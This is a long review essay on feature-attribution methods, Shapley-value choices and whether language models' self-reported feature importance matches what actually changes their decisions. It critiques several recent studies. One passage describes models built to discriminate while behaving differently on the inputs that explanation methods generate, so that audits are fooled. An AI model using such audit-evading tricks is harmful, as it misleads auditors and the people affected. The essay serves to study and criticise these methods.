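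Chen and colleagues, who ran the LendingClub experiment, found the same effect in health data from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The conditional method still gave body mass index some importance and reduced the importance of the other features. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that two highly correlated features can receive similar conditional values even if the model depends on only one. If income and home ownership always matched in the lender's table, each would get 0.25.

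The main objection to the interventional method is that, like shuffling, it tests the model on unrealistic cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional values, raises the same objection.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how someone could exploit this weakness. Slack and others had earlier built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases that a popular interventional method generates, so the method's explanations made the models look fair. This is a serious problem for an auditor who doesn't trust the model's developer.

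Some researchers also see an advantage in crediting features the model never reads. Kumar and colleagues connect this to redlining, in which a lender discriminates by using neighbourhood as a proxy for race. A method that credits a protected attribute the model never received could expose such a proxy. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis can find proxies too, so this benefit alone is a weak reason to choose the conditional method.

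The conditional method also requires knowing how the features are related for every possible set of known features, and the estimates can be poor when few cases match. Its results also depend on which columns are included. Suppose the lender's table has a "rents" column that is always the opposite of home ownership. For the high-income homeowner, income's conditional value falls from 0.2 to 0.13, and home ownership and renting get about 0.18 each. Together they get 0.37, up from 0.3 for home ownership alone, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

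Causal knowledge can change the division again. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and others to count only orders in which causes come before their effects. If income leads to home ownership, income always comes first and gets 0.4, leaving 0.1 for home ownership. If the causal direction were reversed, home ownership would get the full 0.5. Kumar and colleagues see this sensitivity to prior assumptions as a significant limitation.

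### Choosing by purpose

The two methods agree when features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct for correlated features, because the methods define a missing feature differently. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a decomposition that connects the two methods.

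Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, make a similar distinction for predicting labels. Someone choosing which data to collect should treat shared information as redundant, while someone asking which measurements carry a signal may want to divide the credit for it among them. In the lender's table, a linear formula for repayment explains 36% of the variance. Removing home ownership does not change this figure, while removing income lowers it to 23%. The classical decomposition that Du and colleagues extend credits income with about 24 of the 36 percentage points and home ownership with about 12, even though including home ownership does not improve the predictions.

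Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the methods a catch-22 and doubt that Shapley values suit most of the purposes people have for explanations. Their criticisms are sound, but one method is still more useful than the other for some questions. The interventional method correctly shows that the lender's decisions respond only to home ownership, and the model's rule gives a definite output for every combination of inputs the method tests. The conditional values of 0.2 and 0.3 mix that rule with the correlation between income and home ownership, and a reader cannot separate the two without more information.

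Neither method measures effects on repayment. "Interventional" refers to changes in the model's input, so a value of 0.5 for home ownership is not evidence that buying a home makes someone more likely to repay.

### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Correlated features cause a further problem when the question is about more than one trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that under collinearity, meaning strong correlation between features, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. They define the properties as follows:

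- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- A ranking is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof needs only two features and two models. Suppose one lender's model relies more on annual income and another, trained on the same data, relies more on monthly income. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Whichever feature comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the other feature.

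Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The theorem's only substantial assumption is what they call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. The contradiction follows almost immediately from this property, so the important question is when the property holds.

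Their main argument for the property is based on symmetry. Suppose swapping two features in the data would leave every statistical relationship the same. If a model relies more on one of them, switching those two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the other. A training procedure with no built-in preference between the features could produce either model.

Correlation alone does not create this symmetry. Income and home ownership have a correlation of 0.8 in the lender's table, but a model using income is right 80% of the time and one using home ownership 74%. A procedure that reliably found the best model would choose income every time. Caraker and colleagues accept that a large enough difference in the features' effects can stabilise the ranking, but their experiments don't establish how large it must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the order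 reversed in 48% of comparisons in one experiment and never in another.

Caraker and colleagues also claim that switching to conditional Shapley values does not help when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. This cannot be true of exact duplicates. Kumar and colleagues' analysis shows that duplicates have equal conditional values in every model, so no two models rank them in opposite orders and the theorem does not apply. The symmetry argument still works for features that are highly correlated but not identical. Caraker and colleagues' experiment on this point did not test conditional values, because it used an interventional implementation.

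The problem seems common. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Its severity depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, so a feature that happens to be chosen early can keep its advantage. Random forests build their trees independently, which tends to even out the importance of interchangeable features.

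A ranking doesn't need to be stable across retraining if the goal is to study one fixed model. The lender's model relies on home ownership, and a faithful ranking can reflect that even if another training run would have produced a different model. The symmetry argument is also weaker for a language model that decides from named features, because it may treat "annual income" and "monthly income" differently even when the numbers contain the same information.

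Caraker and colleagues claim that a fairness audit can be a coin flip. They describe two auditors who examine models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, and who reach opposite conclusions about a proxy. Each auditor could be right about the model they examined. Their disagreement is a reason to audit the model in use, and to audit it again after retraining.

### Grouping correlated features

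One option is to give up completeness and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues average importance scores over many separately trained models and report features as tied when the remaining difference could be due to chance. On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced how often pairs of correlated features changed order, from 16–19% to 3–4%. Some pairs need more models. The order of two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset still changed 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and it stopped changing only with 50.

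The averages describe what a training procedure tends to produce, so they are useful to a researcher making general claims about such models but of little use to an applicant rejected by one particular model.

Another option is to treat correlated features as a single feature from the start. This works well for annual and monthly income, which measure the same thing, because few people care which column a model used. It also solves the problem of the duplicated "rents" column. If home ownership and renting count as one feature, their joint conditional value returns to 0.3 and income's to 0.2. A ranking of groups can still be unstable if two groups are about equally important, but it no longer depends on arbitrary choices between near-identical columns.

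Grouping features is less suitable when they mean different things. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could tell refused applicants that income and debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main risk factors, so that the explanation would stay the same after retraining. If the lender in the example gave "income and home ownership" as a joint reason, the explanation would be stable but would hide that only home ownership affected the decision. A low-income renter might spend a year trying to earn more and then be refused again.

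The same problem arises when one feature in a group is a proxy for a protected attribute. Postcode and income may be highly correlated, but a regulator investigating redlining needs to know which of them the model uses, and a joint score cannot show this. The regulator can find out by changing the postcode on otherwise identical applications, provided the new combinations are realistic enough for the model's decisions to be meaningful.

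## The three measures compared on the same data

Ranking the same features by each measure and correlating each pair of rankings allows a direct comparison. For the lender's model, the self-reported ranking (income, home ownership, purpose) is the same as the ranking by label association, so their correlation is 1. The leave-any-out (LAO) score, which is the drop in a model's accuracy after deleting a feature from every case, ties income and purpose for first and puts home ownership last. That ranking has a correlation of 0 with each of the other two, so this model's self-report reflects the associations in the data well but is a poor guide to its decisions.

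Li and colleagues made this comparison for nine language models and 15 tables, and they think that most models resemble the lender's. Their average results support this view, but their question was about the data, and many of their LAO rankings are probably mostly noise, so the study can't show whether they are right.

### Nine models and 15 tables

Two of the nine models were commercial, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The other seven were open models with one to eight billion parameters. The data included tables on income, credit, heart disease, criminal risk, congressional votes and flowers, as well as the three MONK puzzles and a synthetic table. Each prompt assigned the model a profession, such as clinical oncologist for the breast cancer data, and told it to rely on what it already knew. In a second run, the prompt also contained labelled examples.

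For each model and table, the researchers ranked the features by self-report, by LAO and by normalised mutual information (NMI), their main measure of association with the label. They then calculated the Spearman correlation for each pair of rankings. These are some of the results:

| Table | Model | Report with NMI | Report with LAO | LAO with NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima Diabetes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.905 | −0.095 | −0.333 |
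| Pima Diabetes | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | −0.286 | 0.952 | −0.286 |
| Adult Income | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.477 | 0.253 | 0.187 |
| Adult Income | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.240 | −0.015 | −0.618 |
| Breast Cancer | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.775 | 0.217 | 0.000 |
| Car Evaluation | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.886 | 0.657 | 0.314 |
| COMPAS (criminal risk) | Mistral-7B | 0.095 | 0.881 | 0.285 |
| MONK-1 | Mistral-7B | 0.500 | 1.000 | −0.068 |

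On the diabetes table, GPT-4.1-mini's self-reported importance closely matches NMI and is almost unrelated to its LAO scores, while DeepSeek-Llama-8B's report matches its LAO scores but not NMI. On the Adult Income table, Gemini-2.5-Pro's report agrees moderately with NMI and rather less with LAO.

Li and colleagues conclude that models "explain like statisticians", because the features they report as important are more often those associated with the label than those that drive their own predictions. They add that an accurate model can still give an unfaithful report. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1-mini had an accuracy of 73% on breast cancer, but the correlation between its report and LAO was only 0.217. However, that accuracy corresponds to 41 of 56 patients, and a model that predicted "no recurrence" for everyone would have been right about 40 of them.

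### How regular the pattern is

Reports tend to agree with NMI better than LAO does. The paper states that they do so "consistently", but there are many exceptions. The report's correlation with NMI is higher than LAO's in 12 of the 18 rows in the main text, and in 91 of the 131 appendix rows that give all three correlations. In 82 of those 131 rows, the report's correlation with NMI is higher than its correlation with LAO.

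The averages over those 131 rows differ considerably between models:

| Models | Report with NMI | Report with LAO | LAO with NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.43 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| The seven open models | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| All nine | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The agreement between the reports and NMI comes mainly from the two commercial models. This makes sense if the reports draw on general knowledge, because more capable models are better at identifying what predicts diabetes or default. The reports' correlations with LAO are close to zero for nearly every model. This could mean that the models can't accurately report what influences their own decisions, or that the LAO rankings are too unreliable to correlate with anything.

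The significance tests suggest that unreliability is a large part of it. The appendix marks 22 correlations between report and NMI as significant, 21 of them positive, but six of the 16 it marks between report and LAO are negative. A significant negative correlation would mean that a model had listed its features in roughly the reverse of their true order. There is no obvious reason for a model to do this, and noise could easily produce such a correlation.

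### A question about the data

The self-report prompt asked what predicts the label, not what drove the model's own predictions. The sample prompt in the appendix also shows the table with its labels filled in, although the models had to predict with the labels hidden. A model that ranked the features in such a table by how closely they went with the label would have answered correctly. NMI roughly measures what the prompt asked about, so a high correlation with NMI means the model answered well, and can't count as evidence that it misdescribes itself.

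Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings may not perfectly reflect the information a model has about its global feature importance. A more basic problem is that this prompt may give a model no reason to mention its decision rule, even if it has perfect information about that rule.

A good answer to this prompt can also have a low correlation with NMI. In MONK-1, only one of the three attributes in the rule is associated with the label on its own. The printed correlations fit an NMI ranking with a5 first, a2 second and the other four attributes tied. Gemini-2.5-Pro's report has a correlation of 0.372 with this ranking, which is the value for a list with a2 second and a5 third. The most natural such list begins a1, a2, a5, the three attributes in the rule. The prompt names the dataset and the puzzle has been public since 1991, so the model may have memorized the rule. Its report also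 has a correlation of 0.943 with its LAO scores. But its accuracy was 62% without examples and 72% with them, so it can't have applied the rule reliably.

Some agreement with NMI has nothing to do with knowledge. On the 20-feature synthetic table, three open models have the same correlation with NMI, 0.645. Since the values match to three decimal places, the models almost certainly returned the same list, most likely the features in column order. The appendix marks all three correlations as significant. On MONK-2, seven of the nine models share a correlation of 0.030, probably for the same reason.

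The paper also uses the low NMI values, which average below 0.08 on 12 of the 15 tables, to argue that regularities in the data can't easily explain accurate predictions. This doesn't follow, because many weak associations can add up. If a yes-or-no feature matches a balanced label 60% of the time, its NMI is only 0.03, but a majority vote of eleven such features with independent errors would be correct 75% of the time. Low values do make the NMI ranking less certain, since the order of several nearly irrelevant features can change from one sample to the next.

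### When deleting a column changes almost nothing

An LAO ranking is meaningful only if the scores differ by more than chance. Li and colleagues report that the standard deviation of LAO scores on Adult Income was 0.00 for Llama3-8B and 0.01 for both GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-7B. On Car Evaluation, it was 0.00 for four models.

The tests were also small. On six of the tables, including Adult Income, the accuracies without examples are all whole percentages, which fits a test of 100 rows. If so, a standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to one row. The tests with examples were even smaller. The accuracies on the German Credit table are all multiples of one ninth, so the best result, 88.9%, seems to be eight correct answers out of nine. GPT-4.1-mini's LAO ranking on Adult Income nevertheless has a correlation of −0.618 with NMI, with a p-value of 0.019. That p-value doesn't account for the possibility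 that one or two changed answers determined the ranking.

DeepSeek-Llama-8B gave every patient in the diabetes table the same label, both with and without examples. GPT-4.1-mini's scores on that table are almost exactly what a constant answer would produce. These two models have the most striking contrast between NMI and LAO, but neither contrast is good evidence of how a model weighs blood sugar against age. Four of the nine models, including DeepSeek-Llama-8B, also have the same correlation between LAO and NMI on this table (−0.286). This would happen if most of their LAO scores were tied and the software left the features in a default order.

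A large spread of LAO scores can be misleading too. DeepSeek-Llama-8B had the largest spread on Adult Income, 0.24, which Li and colleagues interpret as reliance on a small, clearly identifiable set of features. But this model also gave everyone the same answer on the full table. Deleting a column may have switched it from one constant answer to the other, or changed how many answers it returned, which affects the recorded accuracy. Llama3-3B, for example, has an accuracy of 1% on this table because it apparently returned only one answer, a correct one, for 100 people.

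Noise in LAO lowers every correlation that involves it. If LAO rankings from two independent runs had a correlation of 0.2, even a report that perfectly matched the model's true sensitivities would have an average correlation of only about √0.2, or 0.45, with the ranking from one run. A fair comparison requires estimating this ceiling by repeating the deletions on different rows. Without that estimate, better agreement of reports with NMI than with LAO may show only that NMI, which uses the whole table, is the more precise measurement.

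### Rankings that leave features out

The printed p-values also show that many rankings were incomplete. For a correlation ρ between rankings of n features, the usual test calculates

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and compares t with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A correlation and its p-value together therefore determine n. For Mistral-7B on MONK-1, a correlation of 0.500 with a p-value of 0.667 requires n = 3, although the puzzle has six attributes. The same model's perfect correlation between report and LAO comes from those three attributes. The appendix gives it a p-value of 0.000, but a random order of three items matches perfectly one time in six.

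| Table | Model | Features in the table | Features in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | Mistral-7B | 6 | 3 |
| Synthetic | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 20 | 4 |
| COMPAS | Mistral-7B | 25 | 8 |
| Adult Income | Qwen3-8B | 14 | 9 |
| Adult Income | Gemma-4B | 14 | 10 |

The gaps are partly due to the prompt, in which the question called for all the features but the instructions called for the "most important" ones and did not say how many. Dropping the missing features from the comparison removes useful information, because a model that omits a feature presumably ranks it low. On COMPAS, even the correlations between LAO and NMI cover only ten features, although neither measure needs a self-report.

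None of this shows that the models' reports were faithful. A model that listed textbook risk factors but based its decisions on something else would produce the same pattern as a faithful model with noisy LAO scores. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask about the model's own predictions, count changed answers as well as lost accuracy, and use enough rows to make the ranking repeatable.

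Findings on individual decisions differ somewhat. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that self-explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. It tested explanations feature by feature on seven datasets, including one on income and one on breast cancer recurrence. Highly misleading explanations occurred at 1.83 times the baseline rate for radiation therapy and 1.60 times for education level, both of which one would expect to influence the decision. For race, sex and age in the income data, the rate was about the same as the baseline, so there was no sign that explanations systematically hid the models' use of these characteristics.

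### Does the model know the direction of an effect?

A model that can't rank its features might still correctly identify whether each one raises or lowers its estimate. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri and colleagues tested this on three financial tables. The first covered 7,027 Polish companies, 3.9% of which went bankrupt within a year. The second covered 79,206 loan applications. The third covered 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong, 2.1% of whom did not have their licences renewed the next month.

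Four open models estimated a probability for each case. To find each feature's direction, the researchers correlated its values with its Shapley values, which measure its contribution to the model's estimates. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. Separately, they asked the model for each feature's direction from its name alone. In a second version of the prompt, they also requested a short explanation. The models' answers agreed with their own Shapley values for these shares of the features, averaged over the three tables:

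| Model | Answer only | Answer with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

Across all four models and 47 features, the answers were right in 69 of 188 cases without an explanation and in 78 with one. Random guessing among the three options would be right in about 63. Only Gemma-2-9B was clearly better than guessing. Disagreements were common even for the three features with the largest Shapley values.

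AlMarri and colleagues describe the benefit of asking for an explanation as moderate but consistent, though it is consistent only in the averages. Agreement fell in four of the 12 combinations of model and table. The models were also asked to give the answer before the explanation, so they could not have used the written explanation to work out the answer. A gain of nine cases in 188 could well be due to chance.

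### Feature names or an ambiguous question

The researchers attribute the errors to feature names. They think words such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities" suggest a direction, which the model reports regardless of how it uses the numbers in this dataset. In two of their examples, both from the bankruptcy table, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B each described the feature most important to their estimates as having a positive impact, but the Shapley values fell steeply as that feature rose.

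It seems at least as likely that the model misunderstood the question in these cases. The prompt asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task", and on this table the positive class was bankruptcy. High profits are good for a company but lower its chance of going bankrupt. A model that answered "positive" may have meant that profits are good news, or that the feature would be useful for classification, and either statement would be true. On the loan table, the positive class was repayment, which is also a good outcome for the borrower. Agreement there was 42% without explanations and 52% with them, compared with 34% and 36% for bankruptcy. The numbers of features are small, but a misunderstanding would produce a difference in this direction.

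The two explanations are easy to test separately. AlMarri and colleagues suggest replacing feature names with neutral codes, which would remove any cues from the names. Asking "Does a higher value raise or lower your estimated probability of bankruptcy?" would remove the ambiguity but keep the names. If rewording the question alone raised agreement sharply, that would indicate that the models could already identify the direction.

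Some of the disagreement may also come from the models' behaviour and how it was measured. The models were barely better than chance at ranking the cases by risk. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.53 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.64 for Gemma-2-9B, and two of the models were below 0.5 on the licence data. With estimates this weak, many features may have no consistent direction of effect for a model to report. A single correlation would also miss a feature whose effect rises and then falls. The Shapley values also depend on the choice of background cases, as acknowledged in the paper, and each table was summarised with only five.

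### Comparison with a trained model

The language models' Shapley values agreed only weakly with those of LightGBM, the tree-building program, and the agreement varied from table to table. AlMarri and colleagues measured agreement in rank by Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. Gemma-2-9B performed best of the four language models on licences, yet its τ there was −0.35, which means it ordered about two-thirds of the pairs the opposite way from LightGBM.

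These figures compare the behaviour of two models and do not involve self-reports. The study does not compare the reported directions with LightGBM's, so only two of the three pairwise comparisons are available. The missing comparison would show whether the reports describe the data even where they fail to describe the model.

The researchers' loan study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, provides more detail on why rankings differ. AlMarri and colleagues found what they call a strong overlap between the features that matter most to LightGBM and to three language models. Their average Shapley values include these:

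| Feature | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.013 |
| Sub-grade | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| Annual income | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Interest rate | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Term of the loan | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.023 |

The grade is LendingClub's own rating of the loan, from A to G, and the sub-grade divides each letter into five steps. A sub-grade of B3 already includes the grade B, so LightGBM gains little from the grade. All three language models give the grade more weight than any other feature, perhaps because a letter grade is easy to interpret without training.

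This one overlapping pair strongly affects the comparison. Over the ten features for which the study prints values, LightGBM's ranking has correlations of 0.00, 0.04 and −0.09 with those of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Leaving out the grade raises the correlations to 0.38, 0.44 and 0.26. "Strong overlap" fairly describes which features rank near the top, but not their order.

The models also disagreed about the interest rate. A higher rate raised LightGBM's estimate of the chance of repayment and lowered the estimates of all three language models. The language models' direction is the conventional one, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM may have learned a pattern that holds only among loans with the same sub-grade. The two associations could then both be real, because the rate by itself can be linked to lower repayment even if it is linked to higher repayment once the other features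 are taken into account. LightGBM predicted better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.73 against 0.61 to 0.67 for the language models, but its ranking of the features is still not the right standard for judging which ones a language model used.

The loan study shows self-reports for only two features. According to all the models' self-reports, a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. This matched the Shapley values for every model except Gemma, whose estimates rose at high ratios. The reports on sub-grade matched the Shapley values in all three models. Both features have an obvious direction of effect, so the reports would probably have been the same however the models used them.

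Other work on the Adult Income table also suggests that language models favour features with a familiar meaning. Chaudhary and colleagues trained a language model on this table and compared it with XGBoost, another program that builds decision trees. Both relied on capital gains and marital status, but the language model gave relatively more weight to occupation and education. Li and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro, without any training on the table, depended mainly on education and occupation. The agreement is more convincing because one study measured importance by deleting sets of features and the other by deleting whole columns. Chaudhary and colleagues call capital gains and marital status "causal signals", but neither their method nor XGBoost can show that marriage raises income.

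### Explanations that cite words

In text classification, the features are words, and a model reports on them through which ones it mentions in a free-form explanation. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared such explanations with the words that were informative to a simple trained classifier. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, classified 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news articles and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each answer.

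The classifier gives every word a weight for each class. Multiplying the weight by a measure of how prominent the word is in the text gives its contribution, which can be positive (a supporting cue) or negative (a contradicting cue). Patil took the five strongest cues of each kind in a text and counted how many appeared in the explanation. With logistic regression as the classifier, the average shares were:

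| Texts | Supporting cues, right answers | Supporting cues, wrong answers | Contradicting cues, right answers | Contradicting cues, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

Explanations of right answers mentioned more supporting cues and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of wrong answers did. The pattern held with a different linear classifier and with three or seven cues instead of five. Patil concludes that explanations are systematically related to predictive evidence in the text and are not just stories made up afterwards.

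This asymmetry may be less informative than it appears. In the experiments, a cue is supporting if it points towards the class that the classifier predicts, and contradicting if it points away from that class. Suppose an article reports the share price of a football club, and the classifier correctly chooses business while DeepSeek-R1 chooses sport. An explanation written to justify "sport" will mention words like "club" and "league", which count as contradicting cues here. Any explanation written to justify the answer it accompanies would produce the same asymmetry, even if someone wrote it afterwards without knowing how the model decided.

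The study also includes a behavioural test on the news articles. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% when Patil removed the classifier's supporting cues and 85.4% when he removed random words. Relative to random removal, 276 answers went from right to wrong and 230 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the effect is weak. Removing contradicting cues had a clearer effect, raising accuracy to 87.7%, with 270 answers going from wrong to right and 98 from right to wrong. Part of that gain may come from the classifier, which was trained on labelled articles, so its choice of words to remove carried some information about the labels.

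As Patil acknowledges, the cues come from outside the language model, so an explanation can match them without being faithful. The masking test shows that some words that are informative to the classifier also affect DeepSeek-R1. It does not test whether the words cited in the explanations affect DeepSeek-R1 more than the uncited words do. That would require removing the cited words and, separately, an equal number of uncited words with equally high classifier scores.

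### Single items and broad traits

The result of a comparison can also depend on how finely it divides the input. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 816 Chinese participants' answers to a 20-item questionnaire measuring five broad personality traits, the "Big Five". From these answers alone, the models had to predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience.

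The predictions closely reproduced the relationships between the questionnaires. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations in the predicted data explained 92% of the variation in the correlations among real people. The predicted correlations were also about 1.4 times as strong as the real ones, so a correlation of 0.3 between two traits in the participants would typically become about 0.42 in the predictions. Liu and colleagues think the models behave like idealised participants who answer without random error.

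To find out which items mattered, the researchers had other language models read the reasoning that the models wrote before answering and record the items cited in it. For each prediction, this method identified the same key traits as algorithms trained on the participants' data. Within a trait, however, the models did not distinguish more informative items from less informative ones in their reasoning.

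This is partly because the models first turned the 20 answers into a short description of the person and then predicted from that. A description such as "anxious and reserved" preserves the traits but loses most of the differences between items. When Liu and colleagues supplied only these descriptions, the predictions matched the human pattern about as well as when they supplied the original answers. This resembles a test of whether the descriptions are sufficient for the predictions, and it is better evidence about behaviour than the citations are.

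Poor agreement on single items is also less serious than it seems, because with 20 items for five traits, several items measure nearly the same thing, and two equally good algorithms could rank them differently. Grade and sub-grade overlap in the same way in the loan data. A self-report that names the right trait but the wrong item may therefore be accurate enough for someone who wants to know what kind of information the model used, but it would mislead someone who planned to shorten the questionnaire by dropping the items missing from the self-report.

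## Self-reports tested against what changes the decision

Li and colleagues asked models what predicts the label. To test the accuracy of a model's reports about its own decisions, researchers can instead ask it which features influenced a decision, then change those features in the input and see whether the decision changes.

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of self-reported importance, using ChatGPT and 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT judged whether each sentence was positive, gave its confidence and scored the importance of every word. The researchers also calculated importance in two ways, by deleting one word at a time and by deleting random groups of words and fitting a linear formula to the results. The self-reported scores did about as well as the calculated ones. In one version of the experiment, deleting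 the highest-scored words lowered ChatGPT's output by an average of 0.19 for the self-reported scores, and by 0.15 and 0.17 for the two sets of calculated scores.

Yet the three sets of scores disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may have been too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, and their results support this. Deleting the top-scored word reversed the judgement in only 7–18% of cases, and the correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting it was close to zero for every method. Named features allow a better test, because changing one often changes the decision.

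### Three named features

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested what they count as eight models: three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. In the adviser task, each model named the three client features, out of 18, that it said had most influenced its recommendation.

In the other task, the models rated the risk of 100 invented prompts and named the three types of risk that had most influenced each rating. Every prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages drawn from eight categories, including profanity, personal data and jailbreak attempts (text that tries to make a model ignore its safety rules). The researchers measured a passage's necessity by deleting it, and its sufficiency by keeping it and deleting the other risky passages.

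The models were told to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether that feature alone would determine it. The question therefore fits the measures of necessity and sufficiency much better than Li and colleagues' question did. But a single ranking cannot match both measures if they rank the features differently.

These are the averages over the eight models:

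| | Adviser recommendation | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| A stronger feature went unnamed, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| A stronger feature went unnamed, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A model that ranked its three features correctly 35% of the time and randomly otherwise would average a correlation of 0.35. So the stated order is somewhat informative, but a single response is weak evidence of which feature mattered most.

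Four of the eight models are versions of GPT-5.4, so they could have distorted the averages. Counting them as one model lowers the adviser correlation with sufficiency to 0.304 but changes the other three correlations by less than 0.02. The correlations vary much more between models. On prompt risk, the correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.014 for Haiku 4.5.

### Stronger features left out

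A model can name three features in the right order and still omit one that mattered more. Pawar and colleagues compared the weakest feature a model named with the strongest one it left out. In the adviser task, the omitted feature scored higher in almost three-fifths of cases. The rates were lower for prompt risk, partly because a model usually leaves at most one passage unnamed in a prompt with three or four risky passages, but leaves 15 features unnamed in a client profile.

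Choosing the highest of 15 scores also favours features that scored well by luck, because each score comes from only three trials. Suppose each unnamed feature changed the recommendation by chance in 10% of trials, and the trials were independent. At least one feature would then score 1/3 or more for 99% of clients, and the highest score would average about 0.45. The actual average was 0.698, so chance at that rate cannot explain the omissions.

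The first feature that the models named had an average necessity score of 0.731, and the strongest unnamed feature was nearly as influential. The second and third named features averaged 0.583 and 0.482. As a group, the three named features averaged 0.584 and the three strongest unnamed ones 0.561. This comparison somewhat favours the unnamed features, because the researchers chose them by their scores. Even so, someone who monitored only the three named features would miss others that mattered about as much.

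### The average case and the particular case

The models' reports were more accurate about features in general than about individual clients. Pawar and colleagues counted how often the models named each of the 18 client features. These counts had a correlation of 0.903 with the features' average necessity scores and 0.808 with their average sufficiency scores. Financial goals, age and investible assets ranked near the top on all three measures.

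The contrast with 0.349 is partly statistical, because ranking 18 features, some of which hardly matter, is easier than ranking three that all matter. But it would also fit if the models' self-reports were based on which client features usually influence a recommendation and only partly adjusted to each client. When two models named some of the same client features, their agreement on the order averaged 0.873. This statistic is not directly comparable with the correlations with necessity, but such close agreement suggests that the models draw on similar general knowledge.

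For prompt risk, the correlations between how often the models named a category and how much it mattered were lower, at 0.690 for necessity and 0.500 for sufficiency. The models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. Pawar and colleagues call this a salience gap and suggest that the models may emphasise whatever sounds most serious. With only eight categories, one or two misplaced ones can lower the correlation considerably, but a reviewer who counted the stated reasons would still misjudge what raised the ratings.

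### Wording, replacements and reasoning effort

Before the main experiment, the researchers compared 13 ways of asking for the three features. Twelve let the model use its own words, and the other required names from a fixed list. With free wording, asking again about the same case changed 93% of the entries for adviser recommendations and 86% for prompt risk. With fixed names, about 24% changed for both. Much of this drop occurs because a paraphrase no longer counts as a change. Since nearly a quarter of the entries still changed, some of the disagreement with the measured scores must come from unstable reports. Pawar and colleagues also tried four more elaborate prompts, including one that had the model criticise and revise its explanation, but none consistently brought the stated order closer to necessity.

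In a test with two Claude models, the client feature named first had a higher average necessity score than the one named third with both kinds of replacement. When the researchers replaced a feature's value with a very different one, the averages were 0.615 for the first-named feature and 0.322 for the third. When they replaced it with a blank, the averages were lower, at 0.531 and 0.254.

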